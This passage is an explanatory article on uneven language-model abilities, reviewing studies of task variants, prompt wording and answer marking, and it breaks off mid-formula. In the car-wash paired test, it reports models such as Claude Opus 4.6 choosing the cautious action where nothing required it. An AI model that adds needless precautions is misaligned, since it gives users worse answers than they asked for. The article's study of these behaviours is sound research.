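# Uneven abilities in language models, and why performance on similar tasks is hard to predict

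## What does it mean to say that a model's abilities are uneven?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text. Their abilities are uneven, meaning that a model's performance varies sharply across tasks that people regard as similar in kind or difficulty. Researchers call this jaggedness. A model can do one task as well as an expert but fail another that most people would call easier, or fail the first task once somebody rewords it.

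In 2025 Google DeepMind's AI reached gold-medal level at the World Finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts achievements like this with the task of counting how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but models from several companies get it wrong. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from leading developers and published the results in November 2026, so old software does not explain the failure.

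Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. Because they selected for failures, their collection shows that current models fail some easy questions, but it can't be used to estimate how common such failures are among ordinary easy tasks.

### Where the idea comes from

People noticed uneven abilities in computers before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, suggested that it surprises people because the human skills that are hardest to reverse engineer are the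 ones we use unconsciously. A person sees the steam on a mug without noticing any effort, and so assumes the task is easy.

Part of today's pattern fits Moravec's distinction between reasoning and perception well. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers in their test to visual perception. The rest had other causes. Language models also make mistakes on tasks that involve only words and numbers, and the distinction does little to explain those mistakes.

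A newer term, the "jagged technological frontier", comes from a 2023 report by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on a field experiment with management consultants. It means that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem no harder. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that they wanted a name for strengths and weaknesses that did not match human intuitions about difficulty well.

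Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, proposed the term "jagged intelligence" in a social media post in 2024. He presented the phrase as his own, and Mollick replied by pointing to the 2023 paper. In *Phrase*, a note to a mailing list on word histories, O'Toole (2026) judges that the earlier phrase probably inspired Karpathy's. Karpathy's examples in *Jagged Intelligence* came from the models of that summer, which could solve complex maths problems but took 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letter r in "barrier". They could also recognise thousands of species of dogs and flowers but couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped. The next generation of models had no trouble counting letters, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*.

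The post's contrast between models and people has lasted. Karpathy wrote that knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated in humans and improve together from birth to adulthood, whereas models do some things extremely well and fail badly at others, and "it's not always obvious which is which". He did not think the problem was fundamental, and expected better training methods to deal with it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has taken the opposite view. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him as calling the models' poor generalisation "a very fundamental thing".

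### How developers train and test a model

A model works on tokens, units of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text with the end missing and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The Yale Review essay gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after saying a professor gave a student a lower grade than "he", where "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about 175 billion weights.

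Predicting the next token can also be a way of solving a problem, as Bhatia (2026) shows in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*. He sets out to teach a model the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He invents a language of 17 tokens, with one for each tile, one for the empty square, and one for a full stop. Each "sentence" lists the starting board in 16 tokens and then names the tile that moves at each step, so a model that continues the sentence correctly is also choosing the next move.

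Developers then train the model further to make it a usable assistant. Human workers compare several answers and pick the best, and the developers train the model on those preferences. Developers later added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and code, and adjust the weights to make the kinds of attempts that led to correct answers more likely. A program can't check in the same way whether advice is tactful, and this difference is one suspected cause of jaggedness.

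Language models have improved rapidly at mathematics. Mint reports that about five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of grade-school problems, which delighted the researchers. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on the same set. By 2023 the company's best model could solve those problems easily. Mint also reports that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved several hundred open research problems.

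Most claims about what models can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions meant to measure some ability. Each question is called an item. GSM8K, for instance, has more than eight thousand grade-school word problems. A benchmark stops being useful when it is saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI say they built a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, because models already scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

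A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. The same model may do better with a calculator and a notepad than without them. Kelly and colleagues restricted their test to single questions with no outside tools so that the results would reflect the model alone.

### Between fields, between neighbours, between wordings

People use "jagged" for several different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

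The broadest kind of unevenness is between fields of ability. A model may be strong in mathematics and weak in memory or vision. Its capability profile, the set of its separate scores rather than their average, then has peaks and troughs. Mollick, in One Useful Thing, writes that models have improved rapidly in reading, maths and general knowledge but very little in memory, since they do not permanently learn from new tasks. According to Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026), the April 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index cites a leading model that solved graduate-level physics questions but read analogue clocks correctly about half the time. The clock figure may not hold for newer models. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that one of these, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely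 hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

Variation between fields is the least surprising kind, since few people expect a good physicist to have a good memory for faces. Variation between neighbouring tasks is more surprising, because a person would expect them to need the same skill, so that success on one suggests success on the other. Researchers often create a neighbouring task, or task variant, by altering a test item's numbers, names or premises, or by adding an irrelevant detail. In an example from researchers at Apple that The Yale Review reprints, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. A child who can do the sum without the remark about size can usually do it with the remark. The models that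 the Apple researchers tested, which are now old, did substantially worse on problems with such additions than on the originals.

The narrowest kind of unevenness is prompt sensitivity, in which a model's performance on the same problem varies with the phrasing or layout of the prompt, the text that a user types in. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic treatment of the subject, notes that small changes in phrasing, formatting or the length of the surrounding text can flip a result in ways that are hard to predict.

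The line between a rewording and a neighbouring task is not always sharp. The kiwi remark, for example, doesn't change the arithmetic but adds information the reader has to ignore. A workable rule is to count a change as a rewording if a careful person would say that both versions contain the same question and the same information, and as a neighbouring task otherwise.

### The same prompt twice

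A model can also give different answers to the same prompt from one run to the next, which is called run-to-run variation. This happens because the model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token at each step, and the software usually picks from that list partly by chance.

Run-to-run variation is easy to mistake for prompt sensitivity. If a model answers each of two wordings of a question correctly 90% of the time, someone who tries each wording once will see one right answer and one wrong answer in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the wording has no effect. To show that the wording matters, a tester has to run both versions many times and compare the rates of correct answers.

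Two scores help to distinguish occasional success from consistent success. Pass@4 credits a model with an item if at least one of four tries succeeds, while pass⁴ requires all four to succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@4 is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ and pass⁴ is *p*⁴. When *p* is 0.9, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass⁴ is about 66%, so the same model can look flawless or unreliable depending on which score its developer reports.

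Kelly and colleagues extended the strict score from single items to families. Their 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each an original question and three close variants, and a model passes a family only if all sixteen answers, four per prompt, are right. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right but passed only 85.8% of families on average. All five scored 100% on the lenient family score, which requires only one success among the repeated tries.

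GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent and evenly spread over all the questions, it would get the sixteen correct answers in a row needed to pass a family about 70% of the time (0.978 to the sixteenth power). It actually passed 92.4% of families. Its performance must therefore be jagged, with repeated errors in a few families and dependable answers in most. The family score does not show whether, within a failed family, the model nearly always fails one variant or occasionally fails each of the four.

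### Uneven does not have to mean unpredictable

A pocket calculator has extremely uneven abilities. It multiplies faster than any person but cannot write a sentence. The Indian Express points out that this did not make it a replacement for an accountant in the 1960s. Nobody was misled, because everyone could see where its abilities stopped. Similarly, *Deep Blue*, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives as a prime example of narrow AI, outplayed humans at chess but by design could do nothing in unrelated domains.

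A language model accepts any question in ordinary language and replies fluently whether or not the answer is right, so the fluency of its replies doesn't show where its abilities end. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes this problem in terms of local reliability, the chance of a correct answer on a particular task. A model with high average reliability can still be hard to use productively if its local reliability varies and the user has no good way to infer it.

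A model's abilities can also be even while its individual errors are unpredictable. If a model got one answer in ten wrong, at random, in every field and however the question was worded, its abilities would be perfectly even. A user could predict its error rate on any task but still not know which answers to distrust.

### Two claims to test

Writers on jaggedness usually conflate the claim that models are more uneven than people with the claim that this unevenness makes models' performance hard to predict.

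It is not certain that models' abilities are more uneven than people's. MBI Deep Dives' *The Jagged Intelligence of Humans*, an investor's newsletter, quotes a later remark of Karpathy's that humans have much less of this jaggedness "although they definitely have some", and suggests that they may have just as much. People also make mistakes on easy questions. The human raters whom Kelly and colleagues used to check their questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, while Astra, the best model, scored 97.8%. So the claim has to be that a model's successes and failures are more oddly distributed than a person's, not that models make more mistakes on easy tasks. Testing that requires a human baseline, which is the performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group matters, because any single person will also look uneven when compared with a specialist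 in each field.

The claim about prediction starts from how people judge one another. An employer who watches an applicant solve a hard equation can safely assume that the applicant can add, because the two skills go together in people. The Yale Review essay argues that this kind of inference fails for language models. Greater unevenness alone would not establish this, as the calculator example shows, because users can learn where the weak spots are if they stay the same. Karpathy allowed that users develop "a bit of intuition" for them over time. Performance is hard to predict in the sense that matters only if a model's results on tasks people have tried are a poor guide to its results on untried ones.

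## How much does performance change between tasks that look alike?

If a model's results on familiar tasks are a poor guide to its results on new ones, the problem should appear even when the new tasks closely resemble the familiar ones. Researchers test for this by comparing a model's scores on the original items of a test with its scores on task variants of those items.

A lower score on the variants has several possible explanations. The model may have memorised the originals, because benchmark questions circulate publicly and often end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. In that case the score on the originals is too high, and the score on the variants is the more accurate measure. Changing the questions may also have made them harder, for people as well as for models, or made them ambiguous, so that an answer marked wrong is based on a reasonable reading. Some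 differences are due to chance, because many of these tests have only a few hundred questions.

### Familiar tasks with an unfamiliar rule

One way to make a variant of a task is to change a rule that people usually take for granted, such as the number base. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 100. Seven and two make nine, so the last digit is 0 and one carries over. Two, six and the carried one make nine again, so the next digit is also 0 and another one carries over. Both sums use the same column-by-column method, so someone who understands it should be able to do both.

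In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) built variants of this kind, which they called counterfactual tasks. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), they tested leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, on 11 of these tasks. The models did substantially worse on the counterfactual versions, whether or not they were told to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues separately checked whether each model had understood the changed rule. GPT-4 usually had, so confusion about the instructions doesn't explain its drop. Most scores on the changed tasks were still above chance, which suggests that the models had some of the general skill but depended heavily on the usual version of the task.

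People have also had far more practice in base 10 and would make more mistakes in base 9. The drop therefore shows that these models relied on familiarity, but it doesn't show that they relied on it more than people do.

Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for models' failures on the family puzzle in *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2024). The puzzle gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also her brother's sister. The paper reported a dramatic breakdown on this puzzle in models as advanced as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although people solve it easily. Control problems of a similar form ruled out trouble with reading the sentences or the numbers. But this was a single type of puzzle, so the result can't show how common such failures were, even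 among 2024 models.

### New numbers in old problems

The kiwi question comes from an experiment on school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to get 5,000 new questions. They then made another set by adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models: 21 open models with at most 27 billion weights and four models from OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

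| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and suggested contamination as one reason for the higher scores on the original problems. They concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were instead imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

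In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov challenged Mirzadeh and colleagues' statistics. Their main objection is that Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's original score as exact, though it rests on only 100 questions. A model that gets 88 of 100 right could plausibly have got 82 or 94 on another 100 questions of the same difficulty, since the 95% margin of error is about six points either way. The small model Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, which is within that margin.

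When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new numbers, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful because they may come from a copying error. The published table gives Llama3-8b exactly the same average and spread on the new questions as a related model with further training, although the two scored quite differently on the original questions. The same is true of Gemma-7b, one of the three that did worse, and its further-trained counterpart.

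There is weak evidence of a general decline. Ivanova and colleagues picked one model from each of seven families, so that related models would not count as separate evidence, and compared all seven scores at once. The drop was barely significant with the largest model from each family (p = 0.047) and not quite significant with the smallest (p = 0.078).

They also found that the new questions may be harder. One original question is about 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Models make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers. For this template, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three necessary sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters the size of the model's 5.9-point drop over the whole test, but the other templates may not have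 the same fault.

In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. They defend their own assumptions and doubt that extensive statistical testing would add much to their main point.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results more carefully. Their statistical model gives each original question its own level of difficulty, because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, compared with about one expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

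The size of the numbers explains part of the effect. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers overall, and when they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also varied the worked examples at the start of the prompt. For Phi-2, a small model, the drop vanished when it could write a short program to do the sums, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic rather than with working out what to do. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they found was that the models were repeating patterns learnt in training.

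The results don't support the claim that changing the numbers in a problem lowers language models' scores in general, but a few small models do seem to have depended on the original numbers. The strongest models of 2024 showed no consistent drop. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points, o1-mini gained 1.5, and o1-preview lost 3.3, which is within the margin of error for 100 questions.

### An irrelevant remark

The drop in performance from irrelevant clauses is far too large to be due to chance. Ivanova and colleagues applied the same tests to this drop and found that all 25 models did significantly worse when the clauses were included.

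Most models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another question, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, with the irrelevant detail that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90, but the correct total is $291. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight worked versions of the same question, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause, before asking it with the clause. Some weaker models improved a good deal, but the stronger ones they tested did not.

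*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many of these questions were ambiguous. If a question mentions that a few of the fruits are unusually small, a reader may reasonably suspect that those fruits should be left out. Because Apple never released its questions with irrelevant clauses, the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, which gave 945 usable questions. On these, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept 117 questions. On those, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was within two points of their accuracy without the added clauses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

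GPT-4o is the same model that lost more than 30 points in Apple's test, so better training can't explain its recovery. The difference must come from the choice of questions. The test that showed the recovery had only 117 questions, so it could miss a drop of a few points, but not one of 30.

The filter is the weak part of this argument. A language model decided which clauses were ambiguous, and a clause that misleads one language model is likely to mislead another. Removing those clauses may have removed the questions on which models do worse than people. The filter also seems strict, since it removed a clause saying that the items were on sale for €12 each "last month", which most people would ignore if the question gave a current price. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions, while Claude Opus kept 36% when used as the judge instead. The two judges often disagreed, but the drops were indistinguishable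 from zero with either one.

Ambiguity probably explains a large part of Apple's result, but not o1-preview's mistake about inflation, because that question is clear about which prices apply. Someone would have to give the unfiltered questions to people to find out how much of the drop is peculiar to models.

### Harder problems that look the same

A model that has learnt a method may apply it where it no longer works. Replacing the numbers in a problem can't reveal this, because the old method still gives the right answer. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore made two variants of each of 279 difficult problems from American high-school competitions. The simple variant can be solved with the same method as the original, while the hard variant changes just as few words but needs a different method. Twelve doctoral students wrote the variants, and a second person checked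 each answer.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 720 ordered choices and 20 of them fit, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes worked out that all three must sit together, but then went back to the original solution and answered 1/12. It got the variant right in 10 of 20 tries, so its performance also varied from run to run.

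All 18 models did worse on the hard variants. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking went from 92.5% to 91.0% to 78.1%, and GPT-4o from 67.0% to 62.0% to 39.4%. Later models are much better at mathematics, so these figures don't show how large the gap is today.

The hard variants are harder by design, as *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also points out, and students would score lower on them too. To separate the effect of added difficulty from that of misapplied habits, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models. They judged that about 40% of o1-mini's errors (eight) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (five) came from carrying over the old assumptions or method. The percentages are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that much of the drop came from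 the added difficulty.

The same experiment gives unusually clear evidence of contamination. The original problems come from a collection with two parts, one published for training models and one set aside for testing. A model that has memorised solutions should lose points on simple variants of the training problems but not on simple variants of the test problems. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, shows this pattern strongly. With the simple change, its score rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems but fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems, which suggests that most of its apparent skill on the training problems was memory. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, shows the pattern more mildly. Its score fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems and rose slightly on the test problems.

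The strongest models show little of this. On the training part, o1-mini scored 93.9% on the originals and 93.3% on the simple variants. In an earlier experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, models up to GPT-4 lost 58% to 80% of their score when the numbers in problems from the same collection changed. Huang and colleagues take the difference as a sign that newer models handle simple changes better. Contamination can't explain the strong models' losses on the hard variants in the same way, because those models scored nearly as well when only the details changed.

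### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated tries.

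*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that the stated distance leads the model to overlook an unstated requirement. It reproduces answers from Gemini and DeepSeek, one of which lists difficulty walking as the only reason to drive. The examples show the mistake but don't measure how strongly the distance influences the answer compared with the goal.

Li and colleagues measured this in seven open models, whose exact probabilities anyone can read. They gave each model the question with the car wash 100 metres away and computed

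*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. A positive *s* means that the model prefers walking, and zero means that it has no preference. Six of the seven preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ran from 2.2, or odds of about nine to one for walking, to 13.8, or about a million to one. Similar questions about filling a car's tank and replacing a flat tyre had much the same result. Across all three situations, these six models preferred the right answer in only 9 of 108 cases. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which was right in 16 of 18.

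Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its preference for driving to the car wash would be about equally strong at every distance. No model showed this. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance along a similar curve for both destinations, and the car-wash curve was simply lower by a roughly constant amount. In symbols,

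*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + *δ*,

where *d* is the distance and *δ* is a negative number between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The goal of washing the car does count for something, but only as a fixed push towards driving. At short distances the pull towards walking is stronger. The six models that failed switched to driving only once the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

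GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer for a similar reason. It only slightly preferred walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (*s* = 0.9), so a shift of −2.5 was enough to make it favour driving at every distance. Someone who asked it only the original question would have concluded that it understood the car must be there.

The researchers also tried hiding or contradicting parts of the question. Doing this to the distance moved every model towards driving, while doing it to the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. The size of that difference depended heavily on which words replaced the hidden ones, so the researchers rely on the distance curves instead. Those curves are limited too, because they record the answer a model would give immediately, whereas current assistants often write out their reasoning first.

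### The same choice without the hidden requirement

To see whether the problem extends beyond cars, Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 everyday prompts, including closed models that normally reason before answering. On the 142 basic questions with a hidden requirement, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. This fell to 61.5% when an object had to be present at the destination, as with the car wash. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of these questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60.0%. Average scores for other kinds of requirement, such as a shop offering the service needed, were between 82% and 93%. People would regard these as the same kind of practical question, so even fairly recent models perform unevenly on similar tasks.

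A model can still get such questions right by always choosing the more cautious option. If someone is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car no longer has to come along, and a model that still answers "drive" has not understood why driving was right before. Li and colleagues built a second test of 100 pairs, in each of which a small edit removes the requirement and reverses the sensible choice. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the right action for each version. Ten models answered every version seven times.

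The score is *S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R), where *p*(A) is how often a model chooses the cautious action when the requirement applies and *p*(R) is how often it does so after the edit removes the requirement. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always drives scores 0.

| | Requirement applies, *p*(A) | Requirement removed, *p*(R) | Difference, *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
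| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it took the cautious action in 18% of cases where there was no reason to. A test with only the questions that had a requirement would have ranked it first. It came fourth of the ten models on the difference between how often it took the cautious action with a requirement and without one, and nine of the ten scored below the human raters. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the questions on which raters agreed and used those same ratings as the baseline.

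The models again did worst on requirements about presence. On average, the ten models chose the cautious action 73% of the time when such a requirement applied, and at least 92% of the time for every other kind of requirement. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on the presence items, slightly below chance. In one item, the choice is between walking and driving across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

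These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, or to ambiguity, since people agreed on the answers. Added difficulty is also unlikely to explain them, because the paired versions are almost identical in length and wording. Contamination could inflate the scores, because the car-wash question was already famous when Li and colleagues ran their final tests in July 2026. Pairing gives some protection, since a model that has merely memorised "drive" will also wrongly give that answer when the errand is buying the gift card.

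### Can a better prompt fix it?

Users have tried to fix the car-wash mistake by changing the instructions. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, had a model fill in a short form, starting with the situation and the task, before it answered. In one version of the experiment, the model passed 17 of 20 tries. In all 17, it described the task mainly in terms of the car, such as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it wrote about the person. Writing down the goal seems to put the missing requirement into the text from which the model predicts its answer.

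A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the form on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the form alone, the model answered correctly in 20 of 20 tries and then in 100 of 100. When the form was part of a long set of instructions like those companies use in their products, the model answered correctly in none of 20 tries with one set and six of 20 with another. Only two of those six answers gave the reason that "drive" is right, which is that the car had to be there.

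Neither experiment included a version of the question in which walking was correct. Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three general prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first hardly changed its answers when a requirement applied, but made it about five percentage points more likely to answer as if a requirement applied when none did.

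## How much does the wording of one task change the result?

Jo and others gave the model forms and instructions for approaching the car-wash question, so it isn't surprising that its answers changed. Prompt sensitivity is more surprising, because the answers change when only the wording or layout of the prompt does.

### Layout and wording in older models

A prompt for a classification task usually labels its parts, for example with "Passage:" before the text and "Answer:" where the reply should go. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that generate many layouts of such a prompt, differing only in details such as capital letters, line breaks and the punctuation after a label. For each of 53 tasks, they picked ten layouts at random and measured the spread, the accuracy with the best layout minus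 the accuracy with the worst.

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. Several tasks had spreads above 70 points, and the largest, 76 points, came from LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 layouts. Using a larger model, adding worked examples to the prompt, or training the model further to follow instructions did not remove the effect. The 76-point figure is the best known, but the medians describe a typical task much better.

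A good layout for one model was often a poor one for another. In comparisons between LLaMA-2-13B and the much larger LLaMA-2-70B, when one model led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout 14% of the time.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of task instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the rewordings and people removed the faulty ones, which left roughly 175 to 240 versions per task on two of the three benchmarks. The researchers tested each version on 100 items. One task was to write a word that does not contain a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Rewording also changed the models' rankings; on one reasoning task, T0pp came first of 11 models with one wording and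 ninth with another.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two words was longer. It scored 4% when the words stood alone and 70% when they were in quotation marks. Random guessing would score about 50%, so 4% is too low for a model that merely doesn't know the answer. The model more likely replied in a form that the marking program did not accept.

### When the marking is at fault

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from how researchers mark models' answers, and they criticise two common marking methods.

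In likelihood scoring, the program looks up the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer, such as A, B, C or D, and treats the most probable one as the model's choice. It doesn't read a written answer. If the model would naturally have started its reply with "The answer is", all four letters have a low probability of coming next, and tiny differences between them determine whether the model is marked correct. A new prompt layout can change those differences without changing what the model would have written.

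In rigid answer matching, a program searches the model's reply for an expected string of characters. If the expected string is "B" and the model writes out the text of option B instead, the program may mark a correct answer wrong. Whether the model writes the letter or the text can easily depend on the prompt.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They marked the answers with the usual programs where they could, and also with a language model that was given the question and judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model marked the answers, the standard deviation was half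 a point.

The rankings also became steadier. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order under two templates, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For the four open models on the science questions, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

A language model used as a judge could be too lenient and hide real differences between prompts, but results on a mathematics benchmark make this unlikely. The usual scoring program for that benchmark already counts different ways of writing the same expression as the same answer, and its scores varied as little between prompts as the judge's did. So careful marking accounts for the low sensitivity, whether or not a language model does the marking.

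The objection applies to the older experiments. Sclar and colleagues mostly used likelihood scoring, but found even larger spreads when they matched the beginning of the written answer instead. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on two of their three benchmarks. Some of the reported gaps are therefore probably marking errors, but finding out how many would require marking the answers again. The distinction hardly matters to some users, such as a company whose software expects a single letter and can't use a paragraph, even a correct one.

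### What careful marking leaves over

Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues read as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But for the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this happened for 48% of questions.

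Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because the software always picked the most probable next token, which removes most run-to-run variation. But the standard is strict, since a question counts as unstable if just one answer in twelve differs from the rest.

Rewording a task can change many of a model's answers without changing its average score. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong answers become right, the score stays the same. A developer comparing two models on a benchmark can then ignore the wording, but it still matters to someone asking a single question, whose answer may be one of those that changed.

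The rankings were steadier on some benchmarks than on others. On GPQA, the average rank correlation among the four open models was only 0.50, even with the judge. It rose to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues added the three commercial models, but any ranking is easier to reproduce when the models differ clearly in strength.

### Telling wording from luck

Suppose a tester tries a prompt on 200 questions and the model gets 80% right. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that score, is

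√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028,

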